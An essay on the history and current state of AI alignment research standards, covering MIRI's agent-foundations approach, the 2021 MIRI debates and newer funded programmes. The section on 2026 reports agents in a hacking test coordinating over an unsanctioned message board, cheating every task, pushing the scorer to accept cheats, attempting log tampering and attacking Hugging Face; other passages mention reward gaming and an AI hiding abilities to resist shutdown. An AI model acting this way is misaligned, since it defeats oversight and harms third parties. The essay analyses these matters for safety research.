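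Rice and Manheim also say that agent design is a top priority only if AI safety matters, research on machine learning safety is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three ambitious arguments works. Defeating all three arguments would show that agent design shouldn't be the priority, but not that machine learning research will be enough. Similarly, MIRI's failure to meet the demanding criteria doesn't show that anyone can safely do without them. Whether it is safe to do without them depends on whether people will be able to correct a powerful AI's mistakes.

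Progress in language models doesn't settle this either. Soares and Fallenstein had already allowed for an AI that understood its operators perfectly well but pursued something else. Language models have made it much easier to convey what people want, but the demanding criteria were mainly about verifying that a model has adopted this as its own aim, which is still hard.

Ngo makes a related point about Christiano in *What just happened?* He credits Christiano with predicting that AGI would come from ordinary machine learning, but not with finding a research strategy that would make it safe. He thinks people took Christiano's accurate predictions, and his general thoughtfulness, as evidence that OpenAI's research was on the right track. But correctly predicting how AGI will be built doesn't show that a plan for making it safe will work.

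This principle also weakens Ngo's own case for funding MIRI lavishly, which rested on its having recognized the danger early.

Ngo also describes a change in how people justified their research. In 2015 Soares said that MIRI looked for things people still couldn't do even if the challenge were far simpler. Researchers later relied more on a different test, whether a project would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general. Ngo thinks almost any project can pass this test, given a convenient assumption about the future. If he is right, standards slipped partly because the new test was easy to pass, and that could have happened without anyone refuting the old one.

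Some later evidence favours the theorists. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) observes that they made their arguments long before anyone could test them. Physicists could use Michelson and Morley's experiment to choose between Newton's picture of space and time and Einstein's, but alignment had no comparable experiment for years. That lack of evidence may explain why the early arguments won over few AI researchers. The essay counts recent findings as the missing evidence, including the finding that models game the scoring of their training tasks. However, these findings came from experiments on trained models, and while they support the theorists' worries, they don't support their theorems.

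### The conversations of late 2021

People who disagreed about these questions debated them at length between September and November 2021, and MIRI published the chat logs almost unedited. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists participants from MIRI, FHI, Open Philanthropy, DeepMind, Christiano's Alignment Research Center and elsewhere, so many of them had jobs that didn't depend on agreeing with MIRI.

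Christiano and Yudkowsky argued most fully about how suddenly AI would improve. Christiano thought that an AI that was very good at improving itself would come after one that was mediocre at it, so people would see the process speed up. Yudkowsky replied that feedback doesn't work like that, because a tiny change in the design makes an enormous difference to the result, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grow to about 22 billion if the factor is 1.001.

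Alexander doubted that the analogy fits, because AI has no equivalent of a reaction that dies out. Programs that help researchers write code already speed up AI research slightly, so in a sense the process has started. He thought Yudkowsky needed positive evidence that a sudden jump was coming. He was also persuaded to give less weight to Yudkowsky's other main example, the leap in ability from chimpanzees to people. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies want useful products and will quickly make any easy improvement.

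Yudkowsky also replied that progress could look slow from outside until very late, even if the underlying improvement was smooth. Graphs of past progress cannot rule this out. An AI that expects people to switch it off might hide its abilities until it is strong enough to resist, and regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy while dangerous AI advances in laboratories.

The two men struggled to find a prediction on which they differed, because both expected fairly steady progress up to the point at which Yudkowsky thought everyone would die. They eventually found one, which Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that by 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

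An AI reached that level in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Because Yudkowsky had thought the event twice as likely, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. (If no AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, a much smaller change.) Christiano had written in advance that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it revealed little about whether progress is smooth where many people are competing. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* found that AI systems were already performing at about that level before the contest.

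Readers moved a little towards Yudkowsky. Alexander reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of Christiano's kind of gradual change at 69 per cent, down about 4 per cent after the debate. In an informal survey, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). These shifts are poor evidence about AI, but they don't suggest that the more demanding side lost the argument.

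Ngo and Yudkowsky made less progress on their disagreement about consequentialism, Yudkowsky's name for searching through possible futures and choosing actions that lead to high-scoring ones. Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to protect the world from later, dangerous AI would have to reason this way, and that such reasoning is very dangerous by default. Soares compared such an AI's plans to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and mirrors. The plan has to correct for every disturbance, but people don't want it to correct for their attempts to switch the AI off or redirect it.

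Ngo couldn't tell if consequentialism was an exact concept or only a suggestive metaphor, so he asked what it had correctly predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. Probability theory is a tool for organizing what people know, and nobody expects it to predict a new planet as Newton's theory of gravity did. Ngo answered that he still had to know whether the concept made sense before he could ask where it applied. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* describes Ngo as doubting that such concepts apply to the real world as neatly as Yudkowsky believed. Ngo has since taken up agent foundations, but he attributes this largely to what he saw go wrong in the rest of the field.

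Ngo also put forward a more hopeful view in *Ngo’s view on alignment difficulty* (2021). He observed that AIs had met several of the field's great challenges, such as chess, with far less general ability than people had expected them to need. He thought fairly narrow systems might also become superhuman at many kinds of science, and might help with alignment before anyone built something more dangerous. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because an AI able to do such research would be dangerous whatever method it used.

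In the last conversation, Shah gave probably the best short defence of the working criteria. He agreed that consequentialist reasoning was frightening, but thought that many measures that don't solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, and that this might be enough. For example, an AI that only proposes plans would be fatal only if it produced a plan too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. Shah also thought that training might give an AI good enough aims without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid the worst risks. He wished the debate had spent more time on whether AI could help with alignment research, which seemed to him a major point of disagreement.

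*MIRI Conversations*, an outside summary, observes that the participants tended to talk past each other and had trouble finding the source of their disagreements or ways to test them. They clarified what each side expected about the speed of progress but didn't resolve whether people can get enough help from AI before it becomes too dangerous to supervise. Much of the case for the working criteria depends on the answer.

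### The order of events

If one of the three explanations were clearly right, the dates might show it.

| Period | Criteria and research | Progress in AI | Money and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | Karnofsky objects to relying on proof alone; Bostrom and MIRI argue for a solution in advance | Neural networks begin to win image-recognition contests | MIRI and FHI are small |
| 2016 | Christiano proposes prosaic alignment; MIRI announces logical induction | AlphaGo defeats a leading Go player | Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to MIRI |
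| 2017–2018 | Experiments with human feedback begin; MIRI starts a private programme | AlphaGo comes to dominate the best players | Open Philanthropy greatly increases its support for MIRI and FHI, and gives OpenAI $30 million |
| 2020 | MIRI's private programme fails | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | MIRI receives its largest grant from Open Philanthropy; Oxford freezes hiring at FHI |
| 2021–2022 | AI companies train assistants with human feedback and call the work alignment | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | MIRI's spending falls; FHI's governance team leaves |
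| 2023–2024 | Karnofsky describes success without advance assurance; Clymer and colleagues set out safety cases | GPT-4 impresses even MIRI's staff | MIRI parts with its theorists; Oxford closes FHI |

The events of 2024 came too late to cause most of the change. By then the largest AI companies had been doing experimental alignment work for most of the eight years since Christiano's proposal. FHI's hiring freeze could have contributed from 2020, but that was three years after the first major experiments with human feedback.

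Changes in funding are harder to rule out. MIRI was still receiving large donations when it began to wind down its alignment research, so its theorists didn't lose their funding first. But Open Philanthropy made its large grant to OpenAI in 2017, the year the human feedback experiments began. Theory's share of the money and its share of the research started to fall at about the same time, so the dates can't show which fell first.

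The main objections came before the large grants, as we would expect if critics won the argument. Christiano also seems to have changed his mind because of arguments. He wrote several agent foundations papers before he developed his own approach, and nobody had cut off his support. Drexler questioned Bostrom's picture of a single superintelligent agent while holding a senior post at FHI. But Bostrom has reported no fundamental change of mind, and Soares and Yudkowsky kept the criteria after they lost hope of meeting them.

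No technical result seems to have prompted the change in criteria. MIRI published its best theorem in 2016, just as the change was beginning, and nobody has proved that the demanding criteria are impossible to meet. Researchers also never widely agreed that alignment would fail without them. In one forum discussion, a researcher complained that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core staff believed that aligning prosaic AI was impossible, even if it might be very hard.

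Most researchers never had to change their minds about the demanding criteria. The number of people working full time on technical AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of those in the field in 2025 had joined within the previous three years, when experiments on language models were already the normal way to work. Who was hiring matters more for them than the order of events before 2020, and many may never have considered the criteria closely enough to reject them.

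### Deep learning as a common cause

The rise of deep learning fits the timing of theory's decline better than the closures do. It weakened theory outside MIRI by giving researchers something to experiment on from about 2017 and companies a reason to pay them. It also helped persuade MIRI that AGI might come soon, which led the institute to expect less from its published theory.

Shorter timelines seem to have mattered more after 2020 than at the beginning. Ngo recalls a 2019 talk in which Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be only about six years away. Almost nobody at the company sympathized with this view except co-founder Shane Legg. Yet Leike, Ngo and a colleague were already working there on training simulated characters to follow instructions, partly with human feedback. They could do this experimental work even though most of their colleagues didn't share Leike's timelines,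 because the methods were available and suited the company's other research.

Progress in deep learning and shorter timelines convincingly explain what people worked on, but they explain less fully what people would accept as a solution. MIRI saw the same progress and shortened its timelines too. It responded by looking for a more understandable kind of AI, and later by calling for a halt. Someone who expects AGI soon will settle for the available evidence only if they think it might be enough. People who expect the first serious failure to be irreversible have reason to become more cautious as their timelines shorten.

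How deep learning changed people's views of the demanding criteria depended on what they already believed about correcting mistakes and on who employed them. A company that intends to release a model needs a standard that some model can meet. It could adopt the demanding criteria only if it was willing to wait for a theory that might never be developed.

The history of deep learning is a reason not to treat an approach's loss of support as proof that it is wrong. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple networks of this kind can't do. In the textbook example, a single perceptron has to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is present. It can't, because each input alone must take the total past the threshold,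 so both together will also switch it on.

Funding for neural networks in the United States fell sharply around that time. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs alone had not settled it. Researchers knew that networks with more layers could avoid the limits, but disagreed about whether anyone would learn to train them well. In the 1980s they found a practical way to train them, and neural networks eventually became the basis of today's AI.

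Agent foundations may not recover as neural networks did. People remember the perceptron episode because neural networks came back, but many other abandoned programmes never did. Neural networks also recovered by producing measurable results, which agent foundations has yet to do. The episode shows only that a field can withdraw support from an approach while the main question about it is still open.

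### New evidence in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what Greenblatt and the evaluator METR found. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own test environment, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

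The investigators had limited access. According to the report as copied on beSpacific (2026), two METR staff members and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days in total. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Another reader wanted to honour the one agent that had called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

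The incident exposes a weakness in the sort of safety case the power company made for its grid agent. The company inferred a low rate of sabotage from 400 clean tests by assuming that the tests were independent. If agents can communicate, or copies of one model all follow the same hidden policy, 400 clean results may provide little more evidence than one. At the same level of confidence, a single clean result is compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 95 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent for 400 independent ones.

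The agents' motives were also hard to establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. The two motives could lead to the same break-in but to different behaviour afterwards. METR has asked AI companies to investigate which motives led to their most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. The demanding criteria require a similar explanation, but before the system runs rather than after a failure.

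Supporters of the working criteria can fairly reply that this is how learning from experience is supposed to work. People discovered the failure, survived it and now know to test for secret cooperation. A better safety case would not have assumed that the isolation was secure. MIRI's theorems would not have helped, because the agents coordinated by leaving each other messages, which didn't require proving anything about each other's code. But METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If companies keep having such failures without finding the causes, the chance to learn from weaker systems is worth much less.

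The time for such learning may also be short. In *What just happened?*, Ngo names Christiano among the safety researchers who now take seriously an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more computer chips. Ngo himself doesn't expect this.

Christiano's warning is a forecast and doesn't amount to a return to agent foundations. Researchers can observe models exploiting flaws in how they are graded, and experiments may be the best way to find out how to stop them. But it is hard to argue that the working criteria have succeeded when the person who did most to establish prosaic alignment thinks the danger is this close. He was largely right that researchers would have weaker systems to learn from, but he evidently doesn't think they have learned enough.

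## Where the demanding criteria are still applied

Others share Christiano's view that researchers have learned too little. Since 2025, a draft treaty, a public statement and several research programmes have called for good reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone builds it. New funding should be enough to bring the demanding criteria back if they faded because their backers left, but not if critics refuted them.

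### Conditions for lifting a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares set out MIRI's current position in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if its builders used "anything remotely like current techniques" and had only something like "the present understanding of AI". The second condition is a version of the demanding criteria, because it implies that a much better understanding could change that conclusion.

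On the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write more about how long it might take to solve alignment than about how anyone would know it had been solved. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". Elsewhere on the site, they accept that monitoring can't last forever and suggest that smarter humans could help solve alignment.

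MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

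Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition might lift the halt once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and experts agreed that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously would also be in place.

This relaxes MIRI's old standard by accepting a track record and a consensus as signs that researchers understand something, even though neither explains why a particular system is safe. Governments would probably need such signs, since they would find the theory at least as hard to judge as Open Philanthropy did. The conditions are still stricter than a safety case for one model, because the whole field would have to earn this confidence before superintelligence existed.

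In practice, two governments would decide whether anyone had met the conditions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would at first make up the treaty's Executive Council, and any fundamental change would need their unanimous agreement. A conference would review the treaty every three years, and a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might end the halt early if they feared that someone else was secretly building superintelligence.

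A halt long enough for slow theoretical work would also require limits on research. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10^24 operations to reach today would take fewer than 2 × 10^19 in ten years, far below the level at which monitoring starts. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors might also have to decide which alignment theory to allow, because it might help people build dangerous AI. MIRI once kept its own results private for that reason.

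A shorter demand attracted far more support, with tens of thousands of people signing it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported lifting the ban.

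Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people". That is about as demanding as anything MIRI has asked for. But the call for a ban doesn't specify what should persuade scientists, and they could reach a consensus by reading safety cases. The call therefore shows wide support for assurance in advance, but not for any particular kind.

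### Public money for alignment theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, started a fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and put the fund's total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. OpenAI reports that a typical project gets £50,000 to £1 million.

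The three projects described in the announcement suggest that the 60 are a mixture of theory and experiment, though it doesn't classify them that way. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the mathematics of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they will study whether developers can influence an AI's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

The second project starts with theory and then tests it. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With ordinary methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will produce, which is the problem the power company has with its grid agent. If the new method works on large networks, developers might be able to steer training towards the aims they want.

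The third project is more like engineering. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building an AI with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act as little like an agent as possible, which should reduce the risk that it has hidden aims.

UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones. For the Alignment Project, it chose proposals based on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and the team's ability. Applicants didn't have to show that their work would lead to an explanation of why some future system is safe, so the project funds theorists without holding them to the demanding criteria.

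### Safeguarded AI

Another British programme began with a much stricter aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. Dalrymple was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes how to give an AI system a mathematical guarantee. It requires three things:

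- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

For the grid agent, the world model might describe how each switch affects the flow of power. The specification might forbid the agent to raise the chance of a long blackout by more than one in a million. The company would let the agent act only when the verifier had a proof. ARIA called such a safeguard a "gatekeeper" and promised guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

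This is at least as strict about proof as MIRI's standard, but it doesn't require understanding the AI. The company wouldn't need to know its agent's goals, because the verifier would reject a harmful plan regardless of them. Safety would depend instead on the world model and the specification, so Karnofsky's 2012 objection that a definition of safety can leave something out still applies.

ARIA has since changed the programme twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for the work because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. The programme moved £18 million from that effort to software for writing and checking proofs.

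In 2026 it also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical infrastructure and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than general chat access, in the hope that companies might hold back the riskiest systems, but companies had released such systems openly instead. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time.

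The programme, which ends in late 2027, now mostly aims to prove that software written by AI is correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. An American military programme set a good precedent a decade ago by showing that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter. The human effort needed to write the proofs used to limit the method.

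Ammann still hopes to extend the proofs to physical systems controlled by neural networks. Suppose a controller halves any deviation from a power grid's normal frequency every second. The square of the deviation then falls to a quarter each second, which proves that the frequency will return to normal from any starting point. A quantity that always falls like this is called a Lyapunov function. It may be very hard to find one for a neural network but much easier to check it. An AI could therefore search for the function and a small trusted program could check it, producing a proof that guarantees what the network does without explaining why.

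Safeguarded AI still requires proof before use, though now mostly for what an AI makes and no longer for the AI itself. The programme didn't run out of money, so this is evidence that rapid AI progress influenced the change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple also cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

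### Resolution and the Alignment Research Center

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, started a nonprofit called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*, along with the founders' warning that "alignment is not on track". Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution. Irving explained that a new company in a related field was already called Sequent.

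Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new organization Resolution, previously helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and proposed training AIs to debate. Resolution doesn't think the AI companies' experiments will give anyone "a priori confidence", meaning good reasons, before training a superintelligence, to expect success. It would ideally have a proof of safety first, but expects to "settle well short of this ideal". It wants principled reasons to think that an AI that behaves well where people can control the conditions will also behave well where they can't.

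Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, about a failure in Sparrow, a model his team at DeepMind had around 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects the change from human-level AI to superintelligence to be much bigger than the change from factual questions to poetry, and developers have no data from superintelligent systems.

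One of Resolution's aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees, theorems that would show a training method makes unsafe behaviour as rare as necessary, given enough data and training time. Theorists have proved results like this for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove the theorem under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. The approach shares a weakness with logical induction, because developers can't work out from a guarantee about the limit alone how much training is enough.

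Debate shows why the theory is hard. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which two people argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. Some debaters won by giving a long, complicated argument for a false answer. Their opponents suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and neither could the debaters who made the argument, so the judge heard a plausible case with no specific objection to it. Irving says the problem is easy to describe mathematically but that nobody has a good solution. No one can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any of the methods companies use to supervise AI will still work on a superintelligence.

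Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is about 11 times the total of the same funder's four general grants to MIRI. Irving helped develop experimental alignment work and now thinks it isn't enough, which also counts against the view that the demanding side simply lost the argument.

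Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) is smaller, though Resolution describes it as expanding. ARC studies heuristic arguments, which estimate how a network will behave from its internal structure without proving the result. For example, if two safeguards inside a network each fail once in 1,000 cases, a first estimate is that both fail together once in a million. If someone then finds that both depend on the same internal signal, the estimate has to rise. With a good theory of such arguments, the power company might be able to estimate how likely sabotage was without millions of tests. As MIRI did, ARC wants an explanation that developers can use in advance, but it will accept a well-founded estimate instead of certainty.

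### Whether AI can do the theory

Irving told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two or three years. MIRI's leaders thought that even longer timelines left too little time for agent foundations. Irving still wants more theory, partly because he expects AI to do much of it.

Developers can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing proofs. Irving therefore thinks AI could speed up theory more than experiments. Shortly before Resolution started, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution takes such results as a sign that AI can now make real progress on theory.

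But a proof checker can't verify that a theorem is about the right thing. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI isn't yet as good at this as the best human researchers. It also plans to test theories by experiment, and isn't confident that automation will work in time even if the AIs are honest.

Scher and colleagues are more doubtful, because they think early human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Developers would also need good reason to think either that the AIs were trying to help or that uncooperative AIs could be made to do useful work. Soares and Fallenstein raised much the same problem in 2014. Checkable proofs reduce this problem, because a sound checker rejects false proofs, but a dishonest AI could still suggest a misleading definition.

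Ammann's programme similarly uses AIs to write proofs and programs to check them. Ammann says that people don't need to trust the AIs blindly, but that how much the AIs can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

In 2023, one defender of agent foundations said that language models might speed up mathematical safety research but would speed up the development of dangerous AI at least as much, so a pause would be better.

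### The remaining agent foundations researchers

Only a few people still apply MIRI's original standard, including Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy. This table compares them with the larger research programmes.

| Programme | Size | What it wants to show in advance | Compared with MIRI's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations groups | About 8 staff in 2025 | How an ideal agent reasons, and when to trust it | The same |
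| Alignment Research Center | Small but growing | A well-founded estimate of how a network will behave | Relaxed |
| Resolution | $160 million, with 40–80 staff planned | Principled reasons to expect safety, with proofs in simplified cases | Relaxed |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Proof that software or a controller meets a specification | As strict about proof, but doesn't require understanding the AI |
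| Alignment Project | £27 million and 60 projects | No single thing | Doesn't apply it |

Funding for theory has returned, but mostly for work that applies to neural networks or to the code that AI writes. Resolution lists agent foundations among its research areas, though it expects to apply some of the ideas to existing language models. That would make the subject more useful in the short term but might distract researchers from their original question.

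Resolution may also make it harder for newcomers to become theorists. It wants experienced people and doesn't plan to train those who need much guidance. It admits that this could leave fewer opportunities for early-career researchers, and it is talking to other organizations that might train them.

Some theorists think their community has contributed to its isolation. The organizer of the ILIAD conference who defended mainstream research also warned that parts of that community were becoming more dismissive as their influence shrank, which antagonized people unnecessarily and made it harder to win support for theory. Another theorist argued that anyone who rejects the mainstream approach has to do better in a working model or experiment. Such tests persuade other people and are one of the main ways to discover that an elegant idea is wrong. Without them, the theorist feared, dissenters could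 become permanent outsiders who talk about interesting ideas and make no real progress.

MIRI's secret research partly supports this warning, because outsiders could not find out why it was failing. But being polite to mainstream researchers may not get their attention either. One critic of current alignment research had explained seemingly fatal obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, and complained that almost none of them then chose work that could overcome those obstacles.
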